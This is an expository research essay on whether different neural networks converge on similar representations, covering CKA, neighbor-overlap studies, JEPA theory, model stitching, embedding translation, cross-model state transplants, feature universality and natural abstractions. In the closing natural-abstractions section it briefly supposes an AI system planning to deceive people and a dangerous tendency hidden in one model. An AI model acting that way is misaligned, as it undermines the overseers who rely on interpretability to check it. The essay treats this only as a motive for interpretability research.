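Any similarity between two untrained networks must come from their architecture and the inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports results for 800 reasoning problems run through 14 language models and through versions with random parameters. Average CKA was 0.86 between untrained models and 0.61 between trained ones. Untrained models also shared 59 percent of their nearest neighbors (k = 5), compared with 44 percent for trained models. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that learning makes models less similar.

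Width probably inflates these CKA scores, because each input is represented by thousands of numbers and there are only 800 inputs. But the neighbor scores are far above chance, which is below 1 percent, so untrained language models do share neighbors. This is probably because a random network preserves much of the form of its input. The problems came from four benchmarks, and those with similar wording, length or layout will end up close together in almost any network.

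The claim that training makes models less similar is less certain. In the same paper's main analysis, trained models shared 58 to 65 percent of their neighbors and had a CKA of 0.83 to 0.90, about as high as the untrained baseline. Training either lowers the similarity or leaves it roughly unchanged, depending on which figures one uses.

A different measure gives the opposite result. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the step from one item to another points the same way in two networks. They reduced both representations to the same number of dimensions, rescaled them to vary equally in every direction, and fitted a rotation from one to the other on one set of items. They then tested the rotation on another set, measuring agreement by cosine, which is 1 for steps in the same direction and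 0 for unrelated ones. Untrained networks scored close to 0, while trained ones averaged 0.45 for pairs of vision models, 0.73 for pairs of language models and 0.31 for a vision model paired with a language model.

The rescaling step may explain much of the contrast. If one direction in an untrained network tracks the length of a text and varies far more than the others, it can dominate both CKA and the choice of neighbors. After rescaling, it counts no more than any other direction. A high CKA or neighbor score can therefore reflect properties of the input that no network had to learn. Agreement on directions appeared only after training, but it may still reflect shared data or objectives rather than a shared model of reality.

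Architecture is a plausible alternative explanation only when both networks receive the same kind of input. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, an untrained text encoder shared neighbors with an image encoder only at the chance rate of 0.01. Photographs and captions have no surface form in common that a random network could preserve, so similarity between vision and language models must come from learning.

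### Model size and random starts

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) comes closest to isolating size. The researchers used Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and, at each size, compared five that differed only in the random seed used for training. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' next-word predictions, which is 0 if two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

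The models went through four phases. For the first 16 training steps, all of them gave every word about the same probability. From then until step 256, they learned how frequent each word is and became much more alike. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that they slowly converged again, and the larger models converged faster. The smallest ones ended up about as far apart as they had started.

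This supports Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis, that larger networks will end up more alike. But networks can also improve without becoming more alike, since every model kept getting better at prediction throughout the phase in which they diverged. The models' predictions were most similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the", while their predictions for rare words ended up further apart than at the start. Predictions also converged less for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most of a text's information about the world.

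Fehlauer and colleagues measured outputs, and two networks can make the same predictions from different internal representations. All the models also learned from the same data, so the study did not test whether size can overcome a difference in data or objective.

Width is also a problem in studies that compare language models with brains. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found that larger models tend to predict brain activity better. But when one of these studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Wider representations give a linear predictor more numbers to work with, whether or not the network has learned anything. López-Cardona and colleagues still interpret the evidence as support for the Platonic hypothesis,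 but note that size and skill at prediction don't fully explain the match between models and brains.

### Pairs of observations as a training signal

Balestriero and LeCun's theorem gives the objective a more precise role. The networks it covers, called joint-embedding predictive architectures or JEPAs, learn to give both members of a training pair similar representations. A network could do this trivially by giving every input the same representation, so a second condition rules that out. In the version for which Balestriero and LeCun have a full proof, the network f minimizes

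E ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

over the training pairs (x, x′). The condition is that each number in the representation averages 0, has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others.

Suppose the world consists of four equally likely scenes, two with dogs and two with buses, and training pairs always join scenes of the same kind. If the representation is a single number, the best solution is +1 for both dog scenes and −1 for both bus scenes, or the reverse. This solution is the same whether the network sees photographs or captions, as long as each scene can be told apart from the others in both. An image network and a text network trained separately will therefore find the same solution, except that the signs may be reversed.

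The theorem generalizes this. Let p(z) be the probability of a scene z, and π(z, z′) the probability that a training pair joins z and z′. The best representation consists of the leading eigenvectors (the main patterns of variation) of the table

K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z) p(z′))

each rescaled by the scenes' probabilities. If the table is the same in every modality, so is the solution, up to one rotation or reflection. (The solution also has to be unique, which requires a gap between the eigenvalues the network keeps and those it drops.) When all scenes are equally likely, K is proportional to the ratio inside PMI, so this result and the one by Huh and colleagues both rest on which things occur together.

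The important factor is therefore how the pairs are chosen. Two captions of the same photograph by different people describe the same scene in different words. Two fragments of one caption share both scene and wording, so the network may use part of its representation to encode wording, which no image network can match. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-word prediction has a similar form, with the beginning of a text and its next word as the pair. The argument that next-word prediction should therefore produce representations that match those of image networks less well is informal, and they tested it by experiment.

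One study trained three text networks of the same size on the same captions of 29,000 photographs and compared them with the vision model DINOv2. The network that learned from pairs of captions of the same photograph had a neighbor score of 0.232, compared with 0.132 for the one that learned from fragments of a single caption and 0.122 for the one that learned to predict the next word. The scene accounted for 80 percent of the main directions in the first network's representation, compared with 66 and 61 percent in the other two, which fits the proposed mechanism.

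On web text, such pairs also made training far more efficient. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on these pairs, reached 0.109 on the Wikipedia test of Huh and colleagues after 21.6 million samples. With next-word prediction, the same network needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111. That is 42 times as many samples but only 14 times as much text, because each sample for the paired network contained three texts. With 900 million samples, the paired network reached 0.184, ahead of every language model tested, including one with 72 billion parameters that reached 0.154. Its lead over that model means that, on average, 0.3 more of an item's ten nearest neighbors matched, in a small gallery that Koepke and colleagues criticize as too coarse. A further run with a different training setting reached only 0.121.

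More data did not make up for poor pairs. When a smaller network learned only from altered copies of single texts, the score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 as the number of images behind the texts grew from 0.4 million to 51 million. With pairs of texts about the same image, the score rose from 0.090 to 0.115.

Good pairs depend partly on data, because someone has to know which texts describe the same scene. Balestriero and LeCun tested whether this knowledge alone explains the gain by giving the next-word network two captions of the same photograph in sequence. Its score against DINOv2 rose from 0.122 to 0.132, less than a tenth of the way to 0.232. The objective therefore determines how much a network gains from knowing which captions belong together, although placing them in sequence may not be the best way to give a next-word predictor that information.

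The comparison with the 72-billion-parameter model is less informative about objectives. For each web image, the paired network learned from the original text and two machine-written captions, and the captioning program used CLIP, which had trained on images paired with text, to process the images. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the machine captions with a paraphrase of the original text in a smaller run, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. So part of the paired network's lead over large language models comes from captions that already contain visual information. The captions don't affect the comparison with next-word prediction on the same web texts, where the paired network scored 0.184 and the next-word network 0.111.

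## Tests of shared features and exchangeable states, and what they mean for interpretability

Two networks can have identical kernels and still be unable to use each other's representations. In the earlier example, where networks A and B differ by a quarter turn, B's later layers would process A's vector for a truck as a cat. Rotating A's vectors first would fix this, and a rotation can always match networks with identical kernels. Real kernels agree only in part, so it takes an experiment to find out whether one network can use another's representations.

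### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, proposed using a small trained layer to connect the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another, a method now called model stitching. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched together with little loss of performance.

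A stitched network can perform well even if its two halves have little in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched networks trained on other tasks and other types of data into image classifiers, and did the same with clustered random noise. A likely reason is that a classifier's last layers only need enough information to pick the class. If the noise has one cluster per class, the stitching layer can learn to match clusters to classes.

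*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that stitching can also work in only one direction. A network that keeps both shape and color can supply one that needs only shape, but a network that keeps only shape can't supply one that needs both. A test is therefore more convincing if the map between the networks is too simple to do the task itself.

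### Translation without paired examples

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search tools use to find texts with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates one embedding model's vectors into another's. They trained it on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages, so they had no text with vectors from both models.

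Without pairs, the translator has to rely on the overall shape of the two sets of vectors. Jha and colleagues trained it to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from genuine ones. They also required that translating a vector there and back return the original, and that two texts be about as similar after translation as before. For one pair of models, dropping any one of these requirements meant the translator no longer found the right vectors.

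Jha and colleagues tested whether the translated vector was closer to the true one than to any of 8,191 others. Between models built on different base networks, it was for 82 to 100 percent of texts. (Models with the same base network are less informative, because their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation.) On medical records, which are very unlike the training passages, the success rate between different base networks ranged from 1 to 60 percent. It ranged from 0 to 72 percent when one of the models was the image-text model CLIP. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

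If the models had shared only broad groupings, vec2vec could have found the right topic but not the right text. The result is therefore better evidence of detailed shared geometry than the neighbor scores for images and captions. But it mostly concerns text models with similar objectives, and Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to networks with the same objective and modality. Because an embedding is a network's final output, the experiment also doesn't show that one network can compute with another's intermediate states.

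### Plato's Key

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with language models in *Plato’s Key*. One model, the recipient, answers "Berlin" when given "The capital of Germany is". They took the hidden state (the representation at one layer) that a second model, the donor, produces at the word "France", transformed it, and replaced the recipient's state at "Germany" with it. The transfer succeeded if the recipient then answered "Paris".

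The transformation is

ẑ = μ_B + s R (z − μ_A)

where z is the donor's state, μ_A and μ_B are the average states of donor and recipient, R is a rotation and s is a single scale factor. Cheng and colleagues calculated R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts, without training the map to produce right answers. They used a separate set of facts to choose the best layers for the swap, and tested on subjects that appeared in neither set.

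The test covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Swapping in the donor's state had a median success rate of 41 percent, and no control, such as a random rotation, exceeded 2.2 percent. Swapping in the recipient's own state for "France" succeeded only 55 percent of the time, probably because the swap changes one state and leaves traces of "Germany" elsewhere. The donor's state therefore did about three quarters as well. In the five pairs tested in both directions, the two success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points.

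More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can also stretch and skew the space, did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11, although a few thousand facts may be too few to fit it well. Rotating through an intermediate model was 99 percent as successful as rotating directly, as we would expect if the models share one structure and not just separate resemblances between pairs.

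The swap transfers only the identity of the country. The recipient's later layers still retrieve the fact about it, "Paris", from the recipient's own parameters, so Cheng and colleagues call the state a key. They also report that a donor's key recovered 18 percent of the facts that a recipient had stored but failed to recall.

### Does this validate the hypothesis?

Two days later, Trask (2026) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that networks are converging on the same neurons and that laboratories are spending billions on near-copies of one AI. On this view, interpretability, the effort to understand how networks work inside, is probably solvable, because concepts are stable enough to move from one network to another.

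The claim about neurons doesn't follow, because a rotation generally turns each of the donor's neurons into a mixture of many of the recipient's. If the two networks had the same neurons in a different order, reordering them would be enough to align the networks. The experiment also used only facts that both models could recall, so it can't show how much of their knowledge is shared.

*Plato's Key* also doesn't show that similarity rises with scale. When Llama-3.1-8B was the recipient, the success rate was 35 percent with the largest donor (27 billion parameters) and 38 percent with the smallest (2 billion). These pairs from different families show no sign of a trend, but there are too few of them to rule one out. All 12 models are language models, and they probably learned from much of the same web text. The study supports the claim that such models share usable structure, but it doesn't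 show that this structure comes from a common reality.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, limited the overlap in training text by using models each trained on a single language. At most 0.1 percent of the text used to train the non-English models in the main analysis was English. A rotation fitted on translated sentences matched a sentence to its translation 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without the rotation. They then used the same rotation to transfer an English model's state for a country into models of five other languages. The answer for that country became more probable in 66 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 76 to 98 percent when the state came from the receiving model itself and about 50 percent for random states.

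This makes copied text an unlikely explanation, but the success measure is lenient. It counts any rise in the probability of the donor's answer, which, as Zhou and colleagues say, doesn't show that the model's prediction changed to that answer. Their models were also trained on different texts about much the same subjects, since people write about the same countries in every language. Models were more similar when their languages had similar grammar, which suggests that representations depend on the language of the data as well as on the world it describes.

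Transfer has also failed between some models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained a small network to map one model's state for a whole question into another model. The recipient then generated text freely, and transfer succeeded if that text resembled the original question more than 19 others. This happened for one of three model pairs, in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the state came from the wrong question. It never happened in the two pairs where Mistral-7B was the recipient, although the mapped states had matched the right question about as often as in the successful pair.

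Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture, but the recipients also differed in size and fine-tuning, and the test used only 10 questions, each run three times. Cheng and colleagues did transfer states into Mistral-7B, with 34 percent success, so its architecture alone doesn't prevent transfer. They replaced the state of one country's name, which is probably easier to use than a whole question compressed into one vector. The failures are stronger evidence that a close match between states does not guarantee that the recipient can use them.

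### Do networks learn the same features?

In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features and the same circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. They had found neurons that respond to curves in several image classifiers, but called the claim speculative. If it is right, an explanation of one network will help to explain others; otherwise, researchers may have to start again with each new model.

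Individual neurons provide only modest evidence of shared features in language models. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same text as a counterpart in the other models. But a feature need not correspond to a single neuron, so researchers also compare features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's representations into a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Michael Lan and colleagues matched such features across language models in 2024 and found that the matched sets were arranged much more similarly than expected by chance.

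*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that representations built from sparse-autoencoder features were often more similar between vision and language models than the original representations were. The paper proposes that networks agree on which attributes a thing has but differ in how much weight they give each attribute. For example, two networks might both represent a wolf as furry, wild and predatory, but one might give wildness twice the weight. The distances between animals would then differ, but the animals that share most attributes with the wolf would usually still be its nearest neighbors. This would explain why networks agree more on neighbors than on distances. The comparison still measures which items are alike, so it doesn't establish that each feature in one network has a counterpart in the other.

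Sparse autoencoders are also an unreliable way to compare networks, because the features they find depend on how they were trained. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed. In one case, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only about 30 percent of the features were shared. Since the network was the same, the differences came from the autoencoders. Two networks could therefore appear to have different features when they don't, and the features one autoencoder finds are not a unique list of the network's parts.

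Even when features correspond, they may be hard to locate. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes networks with the same architecture and task but different random seeds, including nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters. Their hidden states were related by a rotation that looked completely random. A direction that marks a feature in one network therefore can't be used to find that feature in another until someone has measured the rotation. The author hasn't tested this on models above 10 billion parameters.

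Akarsh Kumar and colleagues posed a deeper challenge in 2025, when they compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and others learned the finished image by ordinary training. The outputs were nearly identical, but the bred networks had tidy internal parts, such as a single parameter that opened and closed a skull's mouth. In the trained networks, the same functions were scattered and tangled. Good performance doesn't guarantee a common internal structure. But a network that learns one picture has very few constraints, so under Huh and colleagues' multitask hypothesis it should not converge. The experiment leaves open whether large models trained on varied data have the same problem.

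For interpretability, the most realistic prospect is to reuse explanations between similar models. If researchers have identified a feature in one language model, they may be able to locate it in another using a rotation fitted on a few thousand examples. They would still have to work out what the feature means by other methods. Transfer is also likely to be least reliable for rare concepts, because Bangachev and colleagues found that models' representations were less similar for uncommon words. A dangerous tendency that only one model has acquired would have no counterpart in other models.

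### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect universality. Most details of a physical system have no noticeable effect far away. A room contains more air molecules than anyone could track, but their effect on a person outside depends on a few quantities that summarize them, such as temperature and pressure. The hypothesis is that human concepts largely correspond to such summaries, and that a wide range of minds and machines will learn the same ones.

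Wentworth and David Lorell make this precise with the idea of a natural latent. Suppose that a system has observable parts X₁ to Xₙ. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Given Λ, the parts are independent, so that P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Anyone who knows all the parts but one can still work out Λ, whichever part is missing.

Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 100 times. Given the kind of coin, the flips are independent, and any 99 of them reveal the kind almost with certainty, so the kind is very nearly a natural latent. The exact number of heads is not a natural latent, because if you know there were 90 heads, each flip carries information about the others, and a missing flip leaves the count uncertain.

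The theorem concerns two agents that make the same predictions about the parts but may use different internal variables. If the parts are independent given one agent's variable, and the other agent's variable can be worked out with any one part missing, then the second variable is a function of the first. For instance, an agent might remember both the kind of coin and the result of the first flip. The flips are also independent given this pair, and the kind of coin can be read off from it.

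The proof is short when there are only two parts. Suppose the parts are independent given Λ, and Γ can be computed from either part alone. Then, given Λ, the value of Γ computed from the first part is independent of the value computed from the second. The two values are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Λ determines Γ. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

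Alignment researchers hope for such a result because they want to locate human concepts in the internal states of AI systems, so that they can check whether a system is planning to deceive someone or give it a goal stated in human terms. If a concept is a natural latent, any system that makes the same predictions and has a variable that makes the parts independent must contain the information needed to compute that concept.

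Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't guarantee that the function is simple, and it could be far too complicated for researchers to find. Balestriero and LeCun prove that representations match up to a rotation, which is simple, but only for a particular way of training. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also doesn't show that networks have variables that meet its conditions, or that the human concepts that matter most, such as well-being, are natural latents. An AI that predicts the world much better than people do would not satisfy the theorem's assumption of equal predictions.

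Similarity between language models is weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because human text contains human concepts. A model that learns to predict this text has to learn what people mean by "capital city", whether or not a mind without human influence would form that category. We would therefore expect the success of *Plato's Key* with capitals and authors even if natural abstractions did not exist. Vision models trained without labels avoid only part of this problem, because people still chose what to photograph.

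Wentworth replies that human concepts need an explanation too. A child can learn a word such as "dog" from a few examples, although those examples fit an enormous number of possible categories. The child must therefore have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word, plausibly by drawing on the structure of the world. This is a good reason to think that language did not create all of our categories. But children also share a brain shaped by evolution, which could lead them to the same few candidates even if a very different kind of mind would not consider them. A stronger test would be to train networks on measurements that people did not select with their own categories in mind, and check whether the features the networks share also match human concepts.
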